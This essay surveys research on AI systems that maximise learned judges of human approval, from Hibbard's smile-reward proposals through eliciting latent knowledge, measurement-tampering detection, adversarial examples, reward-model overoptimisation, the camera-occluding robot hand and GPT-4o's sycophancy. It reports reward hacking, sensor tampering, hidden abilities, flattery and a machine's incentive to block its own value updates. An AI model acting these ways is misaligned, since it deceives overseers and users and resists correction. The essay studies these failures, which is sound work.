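Hibbard published an answer to the delusion box in 2012 and summarised it in plain language in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013). "Wireheading" refers to a 1954 experiment in which a rat pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its own brain. Hibbard asked himself why he did not become a methamphetamine addict, and answered that his motives concern the world as he understands it. His model of the world predicts that as an addict he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now.

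Hibbard (2015) gives a gentler example in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He can't see or hear his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He bases this belief on a mental model built from past observations. If he watches a film, it changes his beliefs about a make-believe world but not about the dogs.

An agent can do something similar if its designers define its utility function on the model it has learned. Let *h* be the record of everything the agent has done and observed, *q* the model it has learned from experience, and *z* one possible course of hidden events that fits the record. The agent cannot observe which *z* is true, so it takes an average:

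**u(h) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z | h, q) · u<sub>q</sub>(h, z)**

Each possible course of events has a value, *u<sub>q</sub>(h, z)*, and *u(h)* is the average of these values, each weighted by its probability under the model. If the value is 1 when a certain woman is smiling and 0 when she is not, *u(h)* is the probability that she is smiling.

Suppose the model's estimate of this probability is 30 per cent without a view of her and 98 per cent with a clear view of her smile. If the machine hangs a photograph of her over the lens, the image shows the same smile. But the record *h* includes the machine's own actions, so the model attributes the image to the photograph and the probability stays at 30 per cent. A reward computed from the image would be 1 whether the camera saw her smile or the photograph. Hibbard points out that the utility functions of Ring and Orseau's reward-driven and goal-seeking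 agents depend only on observations, so they cannot distinguish the two cases in this way.

He supported the idea with two small worked examples. In the first, the world has three hidden yes-or-no variables. The agent can watch two of them or overwrite its view of them, and it scores a point whenever its guess matches the third. By watching, it can guess correctly 99 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it overwrites its view. In the second example, watching earns an average of 0.875 points a step, compared with 0.5 for overwriting. In both, the agent leaves its observations alone because it needs them to score well.

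The examples are less general than they look, because the agent's actions don't affect the hidden variables. The agent can only guess them, so good information always helps. The argument also requires some randomness in the world, because an agent with a perfect model of a predictable world would have no further need to observe it. Hibbard accepted this requirement because he holds that our universe is fundamentally random.

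A larger difficulty is that the model has to contain whatever the goal refers to, and the designers have to describe it before they see the model. In the first example, the description "the environment variable that is not observed" happens to fit exactly one variable. Hibbard acknowledged that such a description might fit none or several. His more realistic example is a utility of 1 when "John Smith is healthy", which requires the machine to find both John Smith and his health in a model it built itself.

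If the word is "happy" instead of "healthy", the problem of magical categories returns. The machine now has to sort the states of its model, rather than pictures, into those where John Smith is happy and those where he isn't, and many ways of sorting them will agree on every case that anyone has checked. A model could predict very well, even about smiles, and still contain nothing that corresponds neatly to happiness. Hibbard replied to worries about bad models that a machine with an inaccurate one would have cruder troubles, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself, but that reply applies only to gross errors.

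### Hibbard's concession and his repair

In the same book Hibbard returned to his first proposal. Hutter had warned in 2005 that a machine rewarded by people might manipulate or threaten them to get more reward, and Daniel Dewey had made a related point in 2011 about machines that alter their surroundings. Hibbard quoted his 2001 sentence about learning to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and wrote that the proposal was open to the same kind of corruption because it might cause machines "to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness". A drawing beside the passage shows a machine that earns a reward for helping a man and then operates on his brain so that the reward no longer depends on helping him.

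Hibbard thereby accepted the objection that Yudkowsky had made with his example of a perfect smile detector, in which the machine wires real human faces into permanent smiles. He did not need to accept that a machine would confuse smile-shaped objects with people, the claim he had found absurd in 2006. Defining the goal on the machine's model of the world does not prevent the surgery either, because a person altered this way really is smiling and may really be delighted, and an accurate model will represent them that way.

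The repair depends on whose judgement counts. Take one person, Anna, and a possible future *F*. Let *V*<sub>then</sub>(*F*) be the rating from 0 to 1 that Anna would give *F* with the values she would have by then, and *V*<sub>now</sub>(*F*) the rating she would give it with the values she has today. Hibbard's first formula used *V*<sub>then</sub>, and he saw that a machine could raise it by changing Anna. He replaced it with *V*<sub>now</sub>, which nothing the machine does later can affect. With invented figures, the difference looks like this:

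| Possible future | Share of the day Anna smiles | *V*<sub>then</sub> | *V*<sub>now</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine helps Anna with work she cares about | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The machine operates on her brain so that she always smiles and approves | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

A machine that counts smiles chooses the operation, and so does one that uses *V*<sub>then</sub>. A machine that uses *V*<sub>now</sub> helps Anna with her work, because Anna today is horrified by the operation.

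Nobody can show the real Anna every future that the machine considers, so the machine uses its model to simulate her as she is today. It generates sights and sounds from a short stretch at the end of *F*, lets the simulated Anna look around, and records her numerical rating. It does the same for everyone on a list of people now alive, then combines the ratings. Because the list is fixed, the machine gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

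Hibbard replaced his earlier rule about the least happy person with an average that first passes each rating through a curve that flattens as it rises. If the curve is a square root, raising someone's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.13 to the total before averaging, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only about 0.05.

To obtain the model safely, he split the machine into two stages. The first stage only observes, while many separate agents converse with people. Each agent deals with only one person, so none can build a model of society and use it to manipulate people. The second stage begins to act only when the model is ready.

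For this to work, the model must contain people in enough detail for the simulated Anna to answer as the real one would, even about situations the real Anna has never met. Hibbard thought designers could manage this without understanding how the model works, because they would question it in ordinary language. They could check its answers to familiar questions, but accuracy on those would not guarantee accuracy on brain surgery or anything stranger.

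Anna's rating is also a proxy for what is good for her. Hibbard described experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women. Many who were then handed the photograph they had not chosen happily explained why they had preferred it. He concluded that people cannot write down their own values. The same experiments suggest some caution about ratings. Averaging the ratings of many people reduces random errors but preserves the errors they share.

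Hibbard also did not want machines to serve today's values forever. He argued that people will change and would regard it as a catastrophe if machines kept serving their old values, so the machine should regularly relearn what people value. This brings back part of the problem. The machine has no incentive to change Anna's values, but if its daily dealings with her change them anyway, it will adopt the changed values at the next update. It may even have an incentive to block the update, since a later version with different goals would serve today's values less well. Hibbard recognised this danger and proposed a further design to address it, in which the machine models itself.

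### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

The simulated Anna judges a future by looking at it and listening to it, so a plan that makes a bad future look good could fool her, even if the machine's model contains the facts that would change her mind. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, made this gap between what a model contains and what a human judge can see into a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their opening example, which is close to Hibbard's machine, a plan might tamper with the cameras "so they show happy humans" whatever is really happening.

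Most of "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concerns a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. A machine operates the building's many locks and devices, and the owner watches through a camera. A *predictor*, trained on past footage, takes a proposed series of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. People rate some of the forecasts, a program learns to imitate their ratings, and the machine searches for actions whose forecasts the program rates highly. Some of those actions may be far too complicated for anyone to follow. They might keep thieves out, or they might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. People judging a simulated robot hand on video had already been fooled in a similar way.

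More cameras would make it harder for the machine guarding the diamond to deceive people, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on continually adding sensors. They preferred to use the information in the predictor. To forecast what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. If people could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still there?", they could reject a plan that would lose the diamond without understanding how the plan works.

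The obvious method is to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. People can train it on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope that it will also answer truthfully about scenes they cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that such training might produce. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and answers accordingly. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the forecast video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

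| Scene | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody touches the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| Training: a thief takes it in full view | no | no | no |
| Training: a thief clumsily tapes a picture over the lens | no | no | no |
| Later: tampering that no viewer could detect | no | no | yes |

Both reporters fit the training data perfectly, because people label only the scenes they understand, and in those scenes what a person would believe is also true. More scenes of the same kind would not distinguish the two reporters. Only a scene whose footage deceived the viewer would do that, and the viewer would label it wrongly. Training on that label would favour the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake, and penalise the direct translator for the correct answer.

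This repeats the 2008 argument, with "what is true" in place of the smiling person and "what looks true to a person" in place of the smile shape. The trainers in Yudkowsky's scenario could have added molecular smiley faces to the negative examples once they thought of them. Undetectable tampering is harder to label, because people would have to know about it from some other source.

Again, the argument does not show which rule a real network would learn. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that direct translation would come more naturally, since the predictor has already modelled what is going on. But they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they counted even one conceivable failure against a proposed method. This is close to the standard Hibbard attributed to Yudkowsky in 2006. Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the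 end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding clearly why the problem is hard.

### Tests for false readings

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides test data for a more limited version of the problem. Each example describes a situation in text and comes with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In a trusted set, the measurements are always right. In a larger untrusted set, some examples are *fake positives*, meaning that every measurement is positive although the outcome did not occur. A detector has to separate these from *real positives* without seeing the true answer for any untrusted example.

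| Dataset | What matters | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a short program leaves a diamond in a list | Shine, hardness and printed name of the contents | Several techniques did much better than simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story meets its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank, transaction records | Clear improvement, but far from perfect |
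| Text properties | Whether a text meets a stated condition | Signs of joy, predictions and film references in a rewritten version | Some improvement, well short of the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Whether a program does what its description asks | Five to ten test cases | No technique beat the simplest baselines |

Of the 20,000 untrusted training examples in the diamond data, 10 per cent were fake positives and 40 per cent were real positives. In one fake, a robber replaces the diamond with a rock of equal hardness, and other code has rigged the vault to report the right shine and name.

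The most successful approach looked for traces of failed attempts. A machine that tries to fool three instruments will sometimes fool only two, leaving measurements that disagree. If a camera reports a smile while a microphone picks up sobbing, for example, one of them is probably misleading. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed. They then used it to flag cases where all the measurements agreed but the internal activity resembled that seen during disagreements. The method needs more than one measurement, so it would not work on a machine with a single happiness score.

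On the diamond data, this probe ranked a real positive above a fake one with probability 0.93. Another probe, used to find positive cases that seemed unlike the trusted ones, reached 0.91. When the researchers set a cut-off intended to let through 5 per cent of the fakes, the two probes let through 3.8 and 3.5 per cent. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how good these results are. They write in one passage that no technique comes close to a probe trained on the true answers, but in their summary they write that four nearly match it.

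The failure on function correctness is discouraging. Telling correct code from code that merely passes its tests is the most practical of the four tasks, and current models do exploit their tests. The researchers were unsure whether their techniques or their data caused the failure. Neither the function correctness dataset nor the text properties dataset contains strong evidence from failed tampering. The experiments also used fixed examples, so they did not test the detector against a machine trying to evade it.

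Later work has mostly studied models that researchers have trained to give wrong answers. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) summarizes work on "quirky" language models from 2023, which made systematic errors whenever a cue such as the name "Bob" appeared. Probes in the middle layers could often recover the correct answer anyway. This is some evidence that a network can contain the information a direct translator would need even when its output is false.

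Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained detectors to flag cases where a model's internal activity differed substantially from its activity on trusted data. The detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers thought such methods might suit low-stakes uses but would need to improve before anyone relied on them for high-stakes ones.

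*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gap between internal signals and reports, but in text instead of sensors. The experimenters altered the output of 19 language models as they were writing it. Every model assigned lower probabilities to the text that followed the change, so the change registered internally, yet almost none of the models reported tampering. When a model did mention something odd, it attributed it to an innocent cause, such as a typing error or a joke. Larger models were not clearly better at noticing.

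*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes changing how a model learns to report by training it under judges of varying quality and telling it how good each judge is. Users would then ask the model for answers that would satisfy an ideal judge. This could favour the direct translator, because an ideal judge would never believe anything false. But the training can include only judges that people can provide. The model might instead learn to satisfy a very careful viewer, who would still differ from an ideal judge on any tampering the viewer missed.

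Researchers have had more success with models that hide an ability. According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Ryd and colleagues took models that had been set up to underperform and recovered almost all their concealed performance, using worked examples and then rewards from a weaker model. Casademunt and colleagues studied censored language models, which withhold knowledge that experimenters did not plant. But the paper also notes that the models in these tests had not been built to resist the techniques. The most important case for Hibbard's machine is a model that does resist, because if the machine's reward depends on passing a detector, it can also earn that reward by finding false readings that the detector misses.

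## From 2014: what happens when a system maximises a learned judge

A machine rewarded by a smile classifier will tend to bring about whatever the classifier scores highest. Yudkowsky thought this might be a tiny smiley face and Hibbard thought it would be a happy person, but neither tested it in 2006. By 2014 image classifiers were good enough to test a similar question directly. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) searched for the images that such networks scored highest, and mostly found patterns that people could not recognise.

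### Breeding images for a high score

Their main network, AlexNet, had learned from 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes, such as "starfish" and "baseball". It gives every image a score for each class, and the scores add up to 100 per cent. The search leaves the network alone and changes the image:

1. Start with random images and keep the highest-scoring one for each class as its champion.
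2. Pick one of these images at random and alter it slightly.
3. Run the altered image through the network and read off all 1,000 scores.
4. If it beats the champion of any class, put it in that champion's place.
5. Go back to step 2, and continue for thousands of generations.

Nobody looked at the images during the search. In one version, the search altered each pixel separately, which produced images like television static. In another, it altered a small formula that computes the colour of each point from its position. Such formulas favour symmetry and repetition. People had already used them to make recognisable pictures on a website where they chose which images to breed from, and AlexNet often classified those pictures much as the people did. Nguyen and colleagues had therefore hoped that the search would also find recognisable pictures.

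A simpler network that reads handwritten digits gave unrecognisable images a confidence of 99.99 per cent within 50 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across classes was about 22 per cent, though 45 classes had an image with a confidence of at least 99 per cent. With images made from formulas, the median reached 88 per cent after 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence for real photographs.

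A third method, gradient ascent, uses calculus instead of trial and error. It determines whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the score, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats. This also produced mostly unrecognisable images with scores of 99.99 per cent.

The images contained some features of their classes. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. An image only needs the features that distinguish its class from the other 999, and repeating them can raise its score. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some copies of a repeated element, the score often fell slightly. A smile classifier with the same weakness might give a higher score to a sheet covered in mouths than to a single face.

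These results support Yudkowsky's general claim, because a network that classified photographs well gave its highest scores to things outside the class. They give less support to his smiley-face example, because a smiley face is a simplified smile that anyone can recognise, whereas many of these images resembled nothing. AlexNet also had no output for "none of these", so it had to divide 100 per cent among its classes even when it was shown static.

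An obvious fix is to label the fooling images as such and retrain the network. On digits, this still failed after 15 rounds, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. On photographs it worked much better, cutting the median score from 88 per cent to 12 per cent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the breeding website in the "fooling" class. It had learned to recognise pictures made by formulas, which probably offers little protection against a search that makes pictures another way.

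Using several judges did not solve the problem either. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores of three networks with different designs, and the search still found images scoring at least 90 per cent for 231 classes. They suspected the problem arose because such networks learn the probability of a label given an image. A system that also learned how probable the image was could discount images very unlike photographs, but in 2014 no such model worked well on images of this size.

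### Training against an attacker

The same search can start from a real photograph. Researchers had already found that an imperceptible change to a picture of a lion could make a network label it a library. They call such altered inputs *adversarial examples*. In the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack M. Davis (2024) uses them to ask how closely a network's categories match human ones and describes two experiments that help explain why they exist.

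In the first, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two high-dimensional spheres, one inside the other. It made no errors on 10 million random test points. But along most of its axes, the network's boundary lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so it would misclassify some points. Random testing almost never finds these points, but a search for errors can find them directly.

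In the second, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that one network misclassified them, then trained another network on them with the false labels. For example, a bird altered to score as a bicycle would be labelled "bicycle", and vice versa. The new network then did well on unaltered photographs. The alterations must have contained patterns that do accompany bicycles in photographs, though people don't notice them. On this account, the first network had learned a rule that fitted its examples but wasn't the one people use.

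*Adversarial training*, which Madry and colleagues put into a standard form, tries to remove these differences:

**min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(x,y)</sub> [ max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> L(θ, x + δ, y) ]**

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, and *L* a measure of how wrong the network is. The attacker picks the alteration δ, within a size limit ε, that raises *L* the most, and training adjusts the network's weights θ to keep this worst-case *L* low on average. In practice the attacker takes a step along the gradient of *L*, shrinks the alteration back to the limit if it exceeds it, and repeats.

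On handwritten digits, an attacker facing such a network had to make changes that mean something to people, such as rubbing out part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4. Santurkar, Tsipras, Tran and their colleagues found in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) that maximising a class score on one adversarially trained classifier was enough to produce realistic images. The same procedure on an ordinary classifier makes changes that are "imperceptible and meaningless", according to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022). This is the best experimental reply to the fooling images, because it shows that maximising a learned score need not produce nonsense.

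Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether such changes affect people. They measured the size of a change by squaring the difference in each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root. By this measure, two photographs from the usual collection are typically about 130 apart. Changes of up to 30, computed to fool the robust networks, also altered what people reported seeing when the pictures appeared for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size had no effect. The networks had evidently come much closer to human categories, but small, well-chosen changes can mislead human judges too.

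Davis connects these findings to a 2018 exchange between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the SmartVault problem. Yudkowsky expected networks trained on human labels to keep "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, however much computing power went into training. Christiano guessed that with enough capacity and data, adversarial training would probably work. Davis, who calls himself inexpert, thinks the 2023 result favours Christiano somewhat, but notes that networks trained by Madry's method remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

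One commenter on the essay doubted that adversarial training could work for human values at all. The method needs a limit on the attacker and a correct label for every altered case. For photographs, designers can allow only slight changes and assume that a slightly altered cat is still a cat. No such limit applies to a superintelligence rearranging the world, and people would have to label truly new situations using judgement that may have squiggles of its own. The objection is serious for Hibbard's design because its machine is not restricted to small changes.

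### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

Many later systems process images with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, or with one of its successors. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers and scores how well they match. Hibbard's trainers could have used it to detect smiles without labelling anything, by comparing each picture with the words "a smiling person".

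Writing in the picture can also affect the match. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, explains that visible words compete with visual evidence for the final score, and that CLIP's successor SigLIP has the same vulnerability. A card with the word "smiling" on it might therefore raise the score of a person who isn't smiling. *From What to How* (2025) traced more than 220 of CLIP's failures to four sources, including words with two meanings (such as "crane") and text inside images. CLIP resisted accidental correlations better than simpler classifiers trained for the task, but did much worse with ambiguous words and text inside images. Larger versions did better throughout.

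*When Surfaces Lie* (2026) found that wrinkle-like changes in shape also lowered the accuracy of four CLIP-type models, by between 32 and 54 percentage points. These studies concern one family of models and measure how easily someone can cause errors rather than what the highest-scoring image looks like. They still show that the change from a million labelled photographs to hundreds of millions of captions did not make such judges safe against a deliberate search.

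Researchers are still looking for sturdier designs. In a 2024 post, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, Stanislav Fort describes classifying several shrunken, noisy copies of a picture at once, an idea he took from the small jumps the human eye makes. A commenter pointed out that this pushes a search towards a picture's overall structure and away from meaningless texture.

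### A robot hand in front of the camera

In the experiments so far, the search could set pixels directly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead trained agents that had to act in video games and simulated robotics tasks, and a learned judge supplied the reward. This is close to Hibbard's two-step proposal of 2001, except that people compared behaviour instead of marking faces.

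A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A network called a *reward model* learns to give each moment a number, so that clips with higher totals are the ones people prefer. If the totals are *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub>, the model's predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is

**P = e<sup>R<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>R<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>R<sub>2</sub></sup>)**

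If the reward model scores one clip 1 point above another, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is 73 per cent, rising to 95 per cent for a 3-point lead. The agent trains on the reward model's scores while people continue to compare new clips. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. On eight standard robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Learned judges can therefore convey goals that are hard to write down, as Hibbard had hoped.

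OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes the method's best-known failure. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The human judges saw only the camera's view and approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

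In the terms of this dispute, the case is a mild form of sensor tampering. The reward model could have learned the judges' preferences perfectly and still rewarded the trick, because the judges were mistaken. Nothing suggests that the robot intended to deceive anyone. It tried many movements, and training reinforced the ones that earned approval. The problem was easy to fix because somebody noticed it and could see its cause in the footage, which would not be true of every trick.

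Christiano and colleagues also tested what happens when people give all their feedback at the start. The reward model learned only part of the true reward, because the agent later reached situations that the early clips did not cover, and maximising that part led to "bizarre behavior". In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training. Their result favours Hibbard's 2004 design, which uses continuing human feedback, over the fixed classifier of 2001, at least while people can still judge what they see.

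### How much of a high score is real

Suppose that each candidate, such as a plan or an answer, has a true value *V*, and that the judge's score is *S = V + X*, where *X* is an error unrelated to *V*. Someone picks the candidate with the highest score. It is likely to be better than average, but also lucky in its error. If both quantities follow normal distributions (the bell curve) with an average of zero, the average true value of a candidate with score *s* is

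**s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))**

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the errors vary as much as the true values, half of any gain in score is real. Take a million candidates whose values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The top score will be about 6.9, and about 3.4 of that will be true value. A perfect judge would have found a candidate worth about 4.9. The imperfect judge is disappointing but useful, and under these assumptions more selection always helps.

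The result changes if very large errors are more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*<sup>3</sup> for *t* of 1 or more, and the true values are distributed as before. Among a million candidates, the largest error is typically 100 or more, while the best true value is only about 4.9. The candidate with the largest error nearly always wins regardless of its true value, which is on average barely better than a randomly picked candidate's. With such heavy-tailed errors, moderate selection improves the true value somewhat, but extreme selection loses nearly all of that improvement.

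If the judge's errors are unrelated to true value, choosing the highest-scoring candidate does at least as well on average as choosing at random, because a higher true value can only help a candidate win. Selection does worse than chance only when the errors favour low-value candidates enough that high scores go with low value. This happens in the smiley-face scenario, because matter used for smiley faces is no longer available to people. Independent error can therefore explain wasted effort but not catastrophe.

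### Where more selection starts to hurt

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when language model answers are optimised against a learned judge. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers, then selected answers by proxy score and checked how the gold model scored them.

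In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the output from the model's usual answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of that number, the gold reward closely followed

**R(d) = d(α − βd)**

At first the term with α dominates, and the true reward rises. It reaches its peak at *d* = α/2β and is back at its starting level at *d* = α/β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

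| Answers to choose from (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| About 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| About 7 × 10<sup>43</sup> | 100 | 10 | 0 |

The last two rows are implications of the formula that no one could test by experiment. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and confirmed its predictions up to 60,000. With weaker proxies, the decline can begin within that range. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, they found a similar curve, *d*(α − β log *d*).

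Normally distributed, independent error cannot explain the decline. The researchers attribute it mainly to the proxy scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping. This is a measurable form of the wrong-category failure. It happens gradually, and choosing answers by the proxy's scores still improves them up to the peak.

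Hibbard had argued that greater intelligence would cure such mistakes, but the experiments suggest that it depends on which part of the system becomes more capable. Reward models that were larger or trained on more data remained more reliable when their scores were used to select outputs. When Gao and colleagues instead made the language model being optimised five times larger, the gap between proxy and gold scores hardly changed, though they tried only two sizes.

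They also estimated the benefit of training a new reward model at intervals. If *k* rounds each cover an equal part of the distance, the formula for reinforcement learning adds β*d* log *k* to the reward, so ten rounds would add about 2.3β*d*. This assumes that α and β stay the same between rounds, which they did not test. Their gold model was a stand-in for people, so the experiments leave out any difference between what judges approve and what they really want. The models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the researchers warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

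Some later methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true reward and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

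Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much selection a given amount of human feedback can support. They treat the true values of answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let *M* be the number of comparisons, *K* the permitted KL divergence, and *p* the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

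**σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})**

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so beyond a certain point further selection cannot help unless people supply more comparisons. Even then, the benefit grows very slowly. Raising *M* from 600 to 300,000 multiplies the feedback by 500 but increases √(ln *M*) by only 40 per cent.

In tests over that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the best achievable reward was close to linear in √(ln *M*). For the smallest proxy, a line in ln *M* fitted about as well, and both fitted far better than growth in proportion to *M* or its square root. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted divergence grow only with the logarithm of the data. Their limit covers only how much selection can gain, so for how much it can lose they cite a 2026 analysis by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in which an agent that optimises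 an objective over a large space of outcomes produces a catastrophic outcome with high probability.

### Thumbs up as a reward

In April 2025 a learned measure of human approval went wrong in a widely used product. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

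According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

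This is a poor proxy failure. Real users approved of the answers and the system recorded their approval correctly, but their immediate approval was a bad guide to whether the answers had done them good. Hibbard wanted his machines to give heavy weight to the long term for much the same reason. His remedy addresses the fault that OpenAI named, but it requires a measure of how people fare later, which a button beneath each answer doesn't provide.

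The case is weaker evidence of over-optimisation as Gao and colleagues use the term. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no measurements of how much each change contributed. A different mixture of rewards could have produced the flattery even if training had not pushed any one of them too far.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured flattery, and the user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to cause the problem, so a model that pleased people too much would tend to do well in it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model. It later said that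 it would block future releases over such doubts, even when trial results looked good.

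## From 2018: systems trained on real human faces

Hibbard wanted his machines to learn from whatever people's faces happen to show, rather than from a deliberate act like tapping a thumbs-up. Several research groups have since built small systems that do this. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) justified theirs much as Hibbard had, arguing that a machine motivated by the satisfaction people express will be less likely to act against their interests. Their experiment tested only whether facial reactions can improve a machine's drawings.

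### Drawings and jokes

The researchers started with Sketch RNN, a network trained on a large collection of human sketches to turn a list of 128 numbers into a drawing. Viewers looked at sketches on a website while their webcams filmed them, and an existing face-reading network scored their amusement, contentment, sadness and concentration. Using the reactions of 28 people to 334 sketches, the researchers trained one network to predict how much a list of numbers would please viewers, and another to adjust a random list to raise that prediction.

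In a blind test with 76 people, the adjusted sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness than the originals. Another 79 people compared pairs of sketches, preferring the adjusted one 2,843 times and the original 1,770 times. The adjusted cats had larger, smiling faces with whiskers. So a machine trained on human smiles drew smiley faces, but drawing was its intended task and people liked the results.

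To find out which expressions meant approval, Jaques and colleagues asked seven people to rate 30 sketches. Contentment correlated with the ratings at 0.58, accounting for about a third of their variation. Some of the rest came from smiles unrelated to the drawing. People smiled at the idea of a computer making sketches, or at their own faces on the screen, and one viewer smiled broadly at a scribble. Viewers also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen, so if a system kept learning, their boredom might count against its latest drawings.

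A robot built at Augsburg University comes closer to Hibbard's design, because it learned while people were reacting to it. Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to shape the humor of a robot*, programmed it to choose among several types of joke, grimace and sound. A webcam and a microphone supplied the reward:

**R = ½ (average smile score) + ½ (average laughter score)**

The robot calculated both averages over the period from the punchline to the end of the joke. Each of 24 students attended two sessions of 25 performances, one with the learning robot and one with a robot that chose at random.

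Over both sessions, the learning robot did not amuse the students more than the random robot did. In the first session, however, the 12 students who met the learning robot were significantly more amused than the 12 who met the random one. Weber and colleagues think first impressions carried over into the second session, which is plausible. But they analyzed the first session separately only after seeing the data, so the positive result is weaker than a planned comparison would have been.

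The learning robot also repeated itself. It used one type of performance at least seven times in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for the random robot. Students sometimes found the random robot funnier, and Weber and colleagues suspect that the students enjoyed the variety. The repetition is a mild unintended result of rewarding each laugh as it comes, which gives the robot little reason to vary its performances over a whole evening. The learning robot also had a credit assignment problem, because some listeners took so long to get a joke that they laughed during the next one.

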